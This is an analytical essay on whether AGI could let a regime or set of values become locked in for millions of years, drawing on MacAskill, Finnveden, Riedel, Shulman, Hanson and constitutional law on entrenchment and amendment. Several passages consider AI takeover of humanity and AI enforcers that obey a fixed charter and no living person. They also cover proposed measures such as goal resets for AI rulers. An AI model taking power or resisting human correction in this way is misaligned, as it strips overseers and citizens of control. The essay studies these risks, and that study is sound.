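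There may also be dangers that nobody has discovered. The universe is less than 14 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years, so forecasts for the next trillion years could easily be wrong. One speculative possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space would change into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so the regime would get no warning, and backups would not protect it.

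| Threat | When it could matter | Could the regime prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion or strikes | At once | Yes, if its AI workers stay loyal |
| Bad information | At once | Partly, but it would probably harm the subjects more than the regime |
| A software flaw shared everywhere | At any time | Partly, with offline reserves and several kinds of AI |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | At any time (for humanity, about 1 in 10,000 per century) | It could deflect most asteroids and survive most eruptions |
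| Disunity among colonies | Once colonies are many light years apart | Yes, by settling only a few nearby systems; otherwise uncertain |
| Aliens | Roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, or perhaps never | No, though it might be able to defend itself |
| The Sun | 1–2 billion years for plants and animals, 7–8 billion for the Earth | It could leave |
| Isolation of galaxy groups | About 150 billion years | No, but isolation would protect it from outsiders |
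| Exhaustion of usable energy | Beyond about 100 trillion years | No, it could only delay it |
| Unknown physics, such as vacuum decay | Unknown | Probably not |

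## How could a lasting regime come about, and how likely is it?

People may never build a regime that could last for millions of years, either because they don't want to or because they try and fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly examine what would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create one. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals even its founders could never change.

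### Who would want one?

Some rulers have wanted influence long after their deaths, as the First Emperor did when he planned for ten thousand generations. Most of the motives that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list are less grandiose. Anyone who cares about the future has some reason to stop it from straying too far from what they want. Libertarians, for instance, might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People who don't know what the long-run future should look like might still want to guarantee that their descendants can keep debating it safely.

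Groups that disagree about almost everything else might also agree that certain things must never happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation or a takeover by someone with cruel and inflexible values. The surest way to prevent such a takeover might be a permanent ban. The three authors note that a regime that could change only through voting or moral reflection might need some of the same methods as one that fixed particular values.

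Even rulers who cared nothing about the distant future might want stability in order to survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would think and negotiate no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. If political dangers sped up as much as technology, an average empire's annual risk of ending would rise from 0.34% to 3.4%, and its chance of surviving 20 years would fall from 93% to about 50%. Leaders who only wanted to finish their careers in office would then need far stronger protection than any past government had, and they would want it for centuries if medicine let them live that long.

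A society with AGI could be extremely rich, so it might be able to afford stability even if the safeguards were expensive. People who already have nearly everything they want would lose little by spending 1% of their income on them. Stability would be worth even more to people with aims that no amount of wealth could satisfy, such as filling as many galaxies as possible with happy people. They would care mostly about how distant resources were used over very long periods.

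These motives better explain why people would want some stability than why anyone would want permanence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest one way that seeking some stability could lead to permanence. A government that wanted to survive the next fifty years might need central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Once these were in place, making itself a thousand times more stable might take little extra effort, although they admit that the effort required could also rise.

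### Could rivals agree to one?

Finnveden and his co-authors see disagreement between powerful groups as a bigger obstacle to a lasting regime than cost. But AI might allow rivals to make bargains they can't make today. A country growing more slowly than its rival may prefer to attack now, because the rival could break any treaty once it was stronger. If the two countries together built AI systems whose goal was to uphold the treaty, and gave those systems enough weapons to enforce it, the faster-growing country would gain nothing by waiting until it was stronger to break the treaty.

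MacAskill points out that each side would have to verify that all military and police robots in both countries would obey the treaty. He thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. They can't yet do this reliably, and the danger of hidden sabotage that Assadi describes would remain.

Two countries that distrusted each other might want such a treaty to expire. But if it ended after fifty years, the slower country would have the same reason to attack in the forty-ninth year as at the start. The negotiators might therefore make the treaty permanent even if neither side had wanted that.

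A lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four conditions under which the world's values might settle by default: people have invented every major technology, they no longer die of old age, they can easily give AI systems any goal, and AI systems are equally capable whatever their goals. New inventions and new generations would then no longer change people's values, and no set of values would have much of a competitive advantage. The researchers consider this combination "not very unlikely".

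### Is lock-in bound to happen eventually?

If a society has some fixed chance each century of entering a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one if it lasts long enough. With a 1% chance per century, the probability that it has entered such a state is about 63% after 10,000 years and more than 99.99% after 100,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this "a solid reason" to expect that society will eventually make some of its features stable.

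The argument assumes that the chance of lock-in per century doesn't keep shrinking towards zero. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance that lock-in ever happens is only about 2%. The chance could fall like this if societies learned from narrow escapes and kept improving their defences against would-be dictators. But better technology could also make lock-in easier, so it isn't obvious whether the chance would rise or fall.

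The 1% also has to be a real risk that recurs every century, not just a reflection of our uncertainty about whether permanent lock-in is possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, and a 50% chance that it is possible and has a 2% chance of happening in each century. The chance of lock-in in the first century is still 1%, but the chance that it happens within 10,000 years is only 43%, and this can never rise above 50%.

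Some other irreversible outcome might come first, too. Imagine that each century brings a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, a 1% chance of extinction, and a 2% chance of an open society so secure that no tyrant could ever overthrow it. Tyranny will then come first only a quarter of the time. (Extinction might not end the matter for the Earth. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, which could then lock something in.)

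Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer some of this. They argue that if many stable states seem fairly likely now and later all become permanently unlikely, something must have been stabilised in between. A secure open society would count as a lock-in on their definition, and so would extinction. This breadth makes the argument much harder to refute, but it also weakens the conclusion. The argument gives good reason to expect that something will eventually be locked in, but almost no information about whether it will be a dictatorship, a bill of rights or extinction.

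### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent in stages. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman pointed out in 2023 that its rulers could begin with enough stability for a few decades and use that time to secure a few centuries. This would let them spread out the cost, wait for better technology, and decide later exactly what to preserve.

A regime could become permanent by using each period in power to secure a longer one, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. During those years they make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. They could also lock in more over time, starting with their own positions and later adding particular laws. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology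 for permanent rule.

The result depends on what "very likely" means. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. They then have a 17% chance of surviving seventeen periods, or about 1.3 million years. With a 99% chance per period, that rises to 84%. But a regime whose chance per period stays the same will eventually fall. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it must become safer with each period. If its chance of falling is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, it has an 81% chance of never falling.

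The same thing happens with annual risks. The table compares three regimes that all begin with a 0.5% annual risk of ending. The first regime's risk stays constant. The second regime's risk is 0.5% divided by *n* in the *n*th century, so it falls to 0.25% in the second century and 0.17% in the third. The third regime's risk halves every century.

| Chance of lasting | Constant 0.5% | 0.5%/*n* in the *n*th century | Halving every century |
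|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 23% | 37% |
| 10,000 years | practically zero | 7% | 37% |
| 1 million years | practically zero | 0.7% | 37% |
| Forever | zero | zero | 37% |

We get these figures by adding up the annual risks, as in the formula for a constant risk. A 0.5% risk for a hundred years adds up to 0.5. If the risk halves every century, the total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 1, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−1), or about 37%. For the regime in the middle column, the total is 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, though very slowly. That regime has roughly a 29% chance of falling each time its age doubles.

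If a regime's risk of falling halves every century, most of the danger comes early. After surviving for 500 years, such a regime would have a 97% chance of never falling, even though its rulers might not yet have anything that looked like a permanent system of control.

But the risk would have to keep halving. By the thirty-first century of the regime's rule, it would be about five in a trillion per year, and the rulers could hardly tell from experience whether their latest precautions had worked. Some dangers might also stay the same whatever they did. Adding a constant annual risk of one in a million lowers the chance of lasting a million years from 37% to about 14%, and makes the chance of lasting ten million years practically zero. Escape velocity is therefore a much better argument that a regime could last a very long time than that it could last forever.

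### Would rulers keep wanting to extend their rule?

MacAskill presented the idea again in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), where he hoped that short periods of reflection might lead to longer ones in the same way. In a comment on it, Jacob Watts objected that the story about a government entrenching itself seems to hold the government's motives constant. Each extension is a new decision, and the people making it may have changed. Khrushchev inherited the means to continue Stalin's terror and chose not to use most of them.

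MacAskill answers in the earlier essay that power helps with almost any goal, so rulers whose aims change will usually still want to keep it. They might even think it reckless to give up power, since fascists could take over later. This is a convincing reason to expect rulers to hold on to power, but a less convincing reason to expect their values to last, because successive rulers could each extend the regime's life and use it for something different.

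He also cites many rulers who tried to suppress competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 they had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These cases are good evidence that rulers often try to entrench their values, but the English one also shows how quickly a successor can reverse those efforts.

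MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have influenced the very long-run future. Their constitution has helped preserve liberal values for more than two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States is the first country to develop superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AI enforces. However, the same constitution protected slavery until 1865. In 1790, it would have been hard to predict which of its values would survive until AI could enforce them.

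### MacAskill's seven mechanisms

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes seven developments that could make the effects of early choices last. Four would give people more control over the future: AGI-based institutions, immortality, the ability to design new minds, and the ability to rewrite one's own. The other three would make disruption rarer: technology so advanced that few surprises remain, power concentrated in very few hands, and defence becoming permanently easier than attack.

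MacAskill's main example of an AGI-based institution is an AGI that controls the police and the army and whose goal is to enforce a constitution. He compares consulting a stored copy of the original AGI to letting the Supreme Court ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. A single country could set up such an institution within its own borders. The institution could be permanent if that country came to dominate the world or could always keep its share of power.

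The ability to design minds could make a dictatorship much cheaper to run. The totalitarian governments Hanson describes spend heavily on spies and guards because their subjects might rebel. A ruler who could design subjects to admire him would hardly need either. Designing minds could also cause lock-in without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end it. With that ability, for instance, parents in a slave-owning society might have raised children who could never come to oppose slavery.

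Adults might also alter their own minds. A religious believer could make his faith immune to all evidence and add a desire never to reverse the change. Others might do something similar because their friends expected proof of loyalty. This would matter for the long-run future only if some of these people held power for a very long time.

If star systems are easy to defend, whoever owns them first might own them forever. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

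Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that a single power would first have to take over the world. This objection is weaker against the 2025 essay, because secure borders could let several powers last side by side. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep competing, with natural selection determining which survived. They would keep competing unless defence turns out to be much easier than attack, and nobody knows whether it will.

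MacAskill expects most of the seven mechanisms to arrive together as a result of an intelligence explosion, so they should not be counted as seven separate chances of lock-in. If each had an independent 20% chance of arriving this century, the chance of getting at least one would be 79%. But if none could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion had a 40% chance of happening, the chance of getting any of them would be at most 40%.

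Some of these mechanisms also require people to give AI lasting authority, and in 2026 most AI leaders who discussed the idea publicly rejected it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and recalled that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei replied that he opposed government by AI, which he distinguished from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (News, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Its chief executive,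 Altman (2026), had already promised in *Our principles* to resist the use of AI to concentrate power "in the hands of the few". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said in an interview that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Such statements are easy to make, and refusing to let AI govern would not stop a human ruler from using loyal AI soldiers to stay in power.

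### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity.

His reasons are mostly about timing. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks that an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and that frightened leaders would then build surveillance and other controls to get through the upheaval. Once they had secured their position for a few years, they could try to extend their rule.

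He also has a good reply to people who worry about an AI takeover but think that all other effects of our choices will eventually fade. An AI takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation run by machines. Anyone who thinks this would make the far future worse already accepts that who holds power this century could matter for a very long time. They would then be odd to rule out in advance that which country won could matter too.

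The estimate is hard to assess because MacAskill gives it as his own view without deriving it. It also doesn't show how likely lock-in is, because the same fall in variance could happen with or without lock-in. Suppose the future will turn out either well or badly, with even odds. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that this century would lock in one outcome permanently and the odds otherwise stayed even. It would fall by the same amount if this century were certain to shift the odds to about 79% in one direction or the other, even though later generations could still end up with either outcome.

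The figure also depends on how much futures differ in value. Variance squares these differences, so a few extreme possibilities can account for nearly all of it. If the best possible future were a thousand times as good as the next best, the estimate would mostly measure how much we will learn this century about our chance of reaching that future. Whether a mediocre world government lasted for a thousand years or a billion would barely affect it.

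## Can a lock-in be undone, or designed so that it can be?

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as other outcomes having become very unlikely, so the overthrow of a regime does not prove that it was never locked in. If a thousand planets each had a regime with a 99% chance of lasting a million years, about ten would fall sooner, although they had been just as locked in as the rest. Ord's wording leaves less room for this, because it requires change to be almost impossible, and anyone who brings about a change was evidently able to.

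In practice, if a regime that seemed locked in fell, it would usually mean that people had misjudged it. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be truly locked in or merely strong. They give it a 1% chance of falling within 10,000 years if it is locked in, and a 50% chance if it is merely strong. If it falls in that time, the probability that it was truly locked in drops to about 2%.

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution can be stable in the face of some things but not others. For example, if only a few people could change a world government's values, it would be stable in the face of everything except those people's decisions. This way of thinking is more useful because we can ask who or what could still change a regime without first deciding whether to call it locked in.

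### Who could end it?

The rulers might change their minds and undo the lock-in. A founder could prevent this by leaving nobody with the power to alter the regime, for instance by building AI enforcers that obey a fixed text and no living person. The rulers might also edit their own minds so that they never wanted to change anything. Either way, nobody could correct the founder's mistakes.

The regime might have an amendment procedure or an expiry date. These are the easiest ways to undo a lock-in for the founder to prevent, because the founder can choose not to include them.

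Accident or decay might end the regime even if everyone in it wanted it to continue. A designer can make this much less likely, but can't rule out a flaw present in every copy or a change in values that every mind regards as progress.

Finally, stronger aliens might bring the regime down, even if it dominated the world and could suppress human rivals.

A determined designer could therefore block most of the ways that people inside the regime might deliberately undo the lock-in. The remaining ways would be of little use to them. For example, a hidden software flaw might take a billion years to matter, and it could just as easily make the regime worse. Anyone who wants future people to be able to correct a regime's mistakes has to build in a way to do so at the start and prevent later rulers from removing it. Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because many constitutions try to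 control how later generations may change them.

### Laws that forbid amendment

An entrenchment clause forbids or restricts amendments to the law that contains it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has one in Article 79(3). Most amendments to the Basic Law need two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. But Article 79(3), as given in Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)* (1949), forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, whatever the majority. Those two articles protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic and federal state.

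The clause works because a court enforces it. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) concerned the Lisbon Treaty, which extended the powers of the European Union. The court held that it could check whether European law respected the "inviolable core" of the Basic Law, and could declare any European law that violated this core inapplicable in Germany. No other German court may make that finding.

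Even this clause leaves a way out, because the last article of the Basic Law allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. Niedobitek (2009) explains that, in the court's view in *Lisbon*, the clause protects Germany's existence as a sovereign state, so Germany could join a European federal state only if its people adopted such a constitution.

The court also decides how far the protection reaches. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones secretly and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Three of the eight judges dissented, and *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva 2004) reports that German lawyers rejected the decision almost unanimously. The ruling meant that Article 79(3) protected less than many people had thought, even though its text had not changed.

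Brazil's constitution has a similar clause, which protects the federal system, elections, the separation of powers and individual rights. The clause isn't on its own list of protected things, so the Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho argued that parliament could abolish the federal system in two steps, first repealing the clause and then passing the amendment it used to forbid. Portugal did something close to this in 1989, when its parliament removed the protection of collective ownership from the list of things it could not amend.

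Da Silva points out that a president cannot extend the powers that the constitution grants to the presidency, even if no article forbids it. He thinks that parliament likewise can't remove a limit on its own power to amend, because that power comes from the people who made the constitution. This is a good argument about what the law permits, but a parliament with enough votes and a court willing to go along could still remove the limit.

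### How Honduras lost its term limit

The Honduran constitution of 1982 went further than Germany's. It limited presidents to a single four-year term and made that limit unamendable. Anyone who tried to change it would lose office and be barred from it for ten years. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya arranged a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to remove the term limit, which he never admitted, and soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica.

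Six years later, a court removed the limit without any amendment. As Landau recounts in *Honduras* (2015), Congress had illegally replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber in 2012. In April 2015, at the request of a former president and fifteen legislators, the chamber held that the term limit and the provisions protecting it violated voters' freedom of choice and freedom of speech. Honduras, which had had some of the strictest term limits in the world, now had none, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

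The drafters had completely closed the amendment procedure and even made it dangerous to suggest a change. But Congress could still choose who interpreted the constitution. Landau notes that many of the politicians who had defended the limit against Zelaya later found it inconvenient.

### Can a rule govern its own amendment?

A constitution that allows amendments raises a different question, which is whether people can use the amendment procedure to change that procedure itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that this involves a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the puzzle as a short deduction. Suppose a club's rule is that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it, and two-thirds of them vote to raise the requirement to three-quarters:

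1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it.
2. Two-thirds of the members have voted for the three-quarters rule.
3. So the three-quarters rule is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first step, because an amendment with 70% support is valid under the first step but invalid under the conclusion. One reply is that the two rules apply at different times. Ross would answer that the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, and that no valid argument can have a conclusion that contradicts its premises.

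Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox* summarises Ross's second argument. An article that sets the conditions for amending a constitution refers partly to itself, since it belongs to that constitution, and Ross thought a statement was meaningless to the extent that it referred to itself. H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" makes perfect sense, because it also refers to other things. Suber thinks Hart is clearly right.

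To solve his own puzzle, Ross proposed that a more basic rule lies behind the constitution. This rule, which never changes, requires people to obey the present amending authority until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on forever. Norbert Hoerster objected with a story about settlers on a desert island who adopt such a rule. After a hundred generations have each replaced the amendment procedure, their descendants may not know what the first settlers agreed, and knowing would make no difference, because all that matters is whether they accept the current procedure.

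Suber reaches a similar conclusion. He believes the contradiction is real but doesn't matter legally, because "law is what is accepted as law". In the United States, 47 states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down such a change. Da Silva takes the stricter view that a new amendment rule breaks the chain of authority and begins a new constitution, even if everyone accepts it and nobody notices a revolution.

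For a regime that runs on software, the puzzle of whether a rule can be used to amend itself is less of an obstacle than it looks. A program can check that a proposal has two-thirds of the votes, replace "two-thirds" with "three-quarters" in its memory, and apply the new figure next time, whether or not the change was logically valid.

### Can a parliament bind its successors?

A parliament with the power to pass any law faces a related difficulty. If it can pass a law that nobody may ever repeal, later parliaments will not have the same power, because they can't repeal that law. If it can't pass such a law, its own power is already limited.

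The traditional British doctrine is that no parliament can bind its successors. If a parliament banned foxhunting "forever", the next one could lift the ban with an ordinary vote. Hart called this kind of power "continuing", because every parliament has it in full and none can give it away. He contrasted it with "self-embracing" power, which a parliament could use to limit itself permanently.

Under the doctrine of continuing parliamentary sovereignty, no parliament can lock in a policy, because none can bind its successors. But no parliament may change the doctrine itself, since one that could abolish it could then bind its successors. So even a system meant to let each generation decide everything afresh has to fix at least one rule.

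### Leaving a constitution behind

People have also escaped entrenched law by ignoring it. New Mexico's constitution let the legislature propose amendments at any regular session, and said that only a special convention could change this rule. In 1964 an ordinary amendment limited the legislature in even-numbered years to a list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. The state's attorney general ruled that this amendment had narrowed the protected rule, although there had been no convention. The legislature then ignored the new restriction as well, and proposed eight amendments in 1970. Suber reports in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* that a later attorney general thought this broke the rules but doubted that a court would strike down the amendments if voters approved them.

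A more drastic method is to replace the whole constitution. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, declared the union perpetual and required all thirteen states to agree to any change. The present Constitution took effect when nine had ratified it. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, cites one scholar's view that it was not properly established until the last state agreed two years later, but by then the new government was already operating. Brazil's military-era constitution was also replaced, in 1988, by an assembly convened under its own amendment procedure. Da Silva considers it legally impossible to use the procedure this way, and therefore regards the replacement as a break with the old order.

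In all these cases, the old rules depended on human enforcers, who went along with the change, but AI enforcers might not. If they controlled the police, the courts and the army, and recognised only amendments made under the existing rules, nobody would carry out the decisions of a new constitutional assembly.

People can sometimes override software that enforces its own rules. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran as a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and took about $50 million. Some users argued that the result should stand because the program had followed its own rules. Most of the network switched to a new version of the software that returned the money, while a minority kept the old version running as a separate currency. This was much like replacing a constitution, and it was possible because the users owned the computers and could choose what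 to run on them. People governed by AI that controlled the computers, the power stations and the weapons would not have that choice.

Reinterpretation by a court, as in Honduras, is harder to prevent. An AI judge still has to decide what "human dignity" means in situations its designers never imagined. A regime could prevent anyone from packing the court by making the judges impossible to replace, but then a bad interpretation, like a bad law, could become permanent.

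### The long reflection

If AI could block these ways of ending a lock-in, it becomes more important to preserve a safe one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausible that a good institution would be stable against all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

Ord and MacAskill have proposed something similar for the whole of civilisation, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. It would then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Ord has suggested that this debate might take centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

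On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a long reflection might undo moral progress that came about by luck. MacAskill answered that values don't change purely at random, because good arguments also influence them, though he thinks their influence is unfortunately weak.

This may explain why the reflection would need to be so long. Suppose that each century values take one random step, and good arguments also push them a tenth of a step in the right direction. After 10,000 years, the arguments will have moved values ten steps, but random changes will typically have moved them about ten steps too, so the effect of the arguments could easily be lost. After a million years, the arguments will have moved them 1,000 steps and the random changes typically only about 100. But this works only if the other influences are random. If propaganda pushed steadily in the wrong direction and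 was stronger than the arguments, more time would make things worse.

Time might also fail to help because, as *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns, restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. Many moral questions have come up only because people invented something or tried living differently, so a society that postponed most large projects for a million years might get very good at debating its existing questions but come up with few new ones.

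### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill recognises that somebody would have to protect the reflection. In a passage of *What We Owe The Future* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, he writes that we may have to lock in some institutions and ideas first to prevent a thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He gives free speech as an example, because better ideas can't spread without it. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market. He fears that without such limits, the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress all the others.

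MacAskill's later idea of "viatopia" is broader. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word for a stage that puts society on course for a future nearly as good as possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill compares the idea to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life but will benefit from having more options. He presents viatopia as an alternative both to designing a perfect society in advance, which people have always done badly, and to solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

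*Why Viatopia is Important* quotes an earlier description of viatopia that mentions a very low risk of existential catastrophe, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful major decisions. The 2026 essay also calls for a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. This is in tension with keeping many futures open, because a future without those structures is one of the options. The two aims can still be compatible, since a rule against closing off options can leave all the other options open, but the people who write the rule have to decide which options matter.

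### Could the guardian become the ruler?

Hanson rejected the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). In his later review of MacAskill's book, he worried that a central power able to make the whole world wait, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to freeze its own values. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. He also suspects that many people want such a power because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair competition. He admits that competition may eventually make values converge too, but guesses that central regulators would do so much faster.

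This is a serious objection, particularly to a very long reflection. Suppose that in each century there is a 0.1% chance that someone captures the government that protects the debate. The government then has a 90% chance of staying free for 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of staying free for a million. So if good arguments need a million years to prevail, the government has to be almost impossible to capture, and building one like that would take much the same technology as building a permanent dictatorship.

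Hanson's alternative is also risky, because unregulated competition might eliminate much of what people care about before they could agree to protect it. A short period of reflection under a limited authority would avoid the worst of both dangers, but it would give people less time to be persuaded by good arguments.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his allies presume to act as humanity's legislators without the consent of people alive today, let alone future people. MacAskill wants the values that guide the future to be open-minded and "morally exploratory". Schliesser replies that anyone who really accepts moral disagreement would also have to tolerate people who are closed-minded and don't want to explore. A believer who thinks that God has already revealed how to live may see a thousand years of debate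 as disobedience. Schliesser expects such people to resist, and thinks MacAskill has no political theory that takes them seriously.

He is right that the long reflection is not neutral. It would stop people from settling other stars until the debate was over, even if they had already made up their minds. But the alternatives aren't neutral either, because if nobody restrains the first settlers, they will decide the matter for everyone else. Some of Schliesser's readers doubted that there was a problem to solve. One, who thought Wisconsin's legislature had stopped answering to its voters, found it easy to believe that bad systems can be stable, but hard to believe that they would last forever.

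### Laws that expire

People might not need to trust an institution as much if it is temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed time, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could instead be measured in computation, because 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000 to digital people who thought a thousand times faster than we do.

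Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and the permanent ones came into force nine years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

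MacAskill would like to apply the same idea to the arrival of advanced AI. In his post on lock-in escape velocity, he imagines that the leading country pauses AI development for one month, then decides whether it needs another. A world convention might also spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year. One commenter pointed out that if each new constitution lasted longer than the one before, the world would gradually become locked in. Another warned that people who opposed a long pause would resist even a short one if they knew it might be extended.

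An expiry date gives little protection if the people who benefit from a law control its renewal. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Reichstag contained only Nazis and deputies who sat as their guests, and it renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

An AI ruler could be designed so that its rule would not be permanent. Formation Research suggests "enforced amnesia", which would regularly reset the ruler's goals, and programmed obsolescence, which would make it gradually worse at its job until it stopped working. Another proposal is to add random noise to the numbers that determine how the AI behaves. The group says this would probably make the AI less capable in general, not just worse at keeping power. It also says a built-in restart would fail if the AI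 could modify its own architecture, so it proposes these methods for AI of roughly human ability and not for superintelligence.

Amnesia might strengthen a lock-in. Shulman's loyal teams would use frequent resets to stop their members from developing new opinions. A ruler that woke every ten years with its original goals might impose the same regime again. A restart would end the regime only if somebody else was ready to take control during it, and a capable ruler would have ten years to prevent that.

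### A charter that two-thirds can amend

Suppose the world adopts a charter of rights, including free speech, fair trials and regular elections. AI systems enforce it and accept an amendment only if two-thirds of all citizens vote for it. No government can ignore the charter, because the AI systems control the police and the army. The charter is stable against everything except a two-thirds vote, which is roughly the kind of stability Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind.

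The first danger is that voters use the procedure to abolish it. A frightened public might give two-thirds of its votes to a leader who promised order and would cancel all further elections. In Hart's terms, the voters' power would be self-embracing, meaning that they could use it to give it up permanently, and a single vote would be enough. To make the power continuing, so that later voters always kept it, the charter would have to forbid amendments that prevented later votes. It could also require two votes ten years apart, so that a single panic could not abolish the procedure.

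Such a ban would also have to forbid its own repeal. Otherwise, voters could repeal the ban on abolishing elections and then abolish them. Suber shows that a single clause can do both, as in "neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Someone would still have to decide whether a particular amendment would abolish elections in practice. For example, taking the vote away from one person in a hundred might be an ordinary reform or the first of many steps toward abolishing elections.

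The two-thirds rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. Just over a third of the voters could preserve a foolish right in the charter forever, and if a two-thirds majority removed a good right, 60% of voters could not restore it later. The charter could let a simple majority restore any right from the original list, although this would favour the founders' views over everyone else's.

Digital citizens would make the vote harder to define. Suppose 400 million out of a billion want to abolish fair trials. If each of them made two copies of itself and nobody else did, they would have 1.2 billion votes out of 1.8 billion, exactly two-thirds. The charter would need a rule about which copies could vote, and the people who wrote it would be deciding who counts as a person long before anyone understood that question well.

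An expiry date for the whole charter would be risky. If voters had to renew it every 20 years and had a 99% chance of doing so each time, it would have only a 61% chance of lasting a thousand years. It might be better to let only the AI systems' control of the police and army expire, and leave the rights in place. Human officers could take over if voters didn't renew that control. But the officers would need weapons and training all along, so anyone who won their loyalty could attempt a coup.

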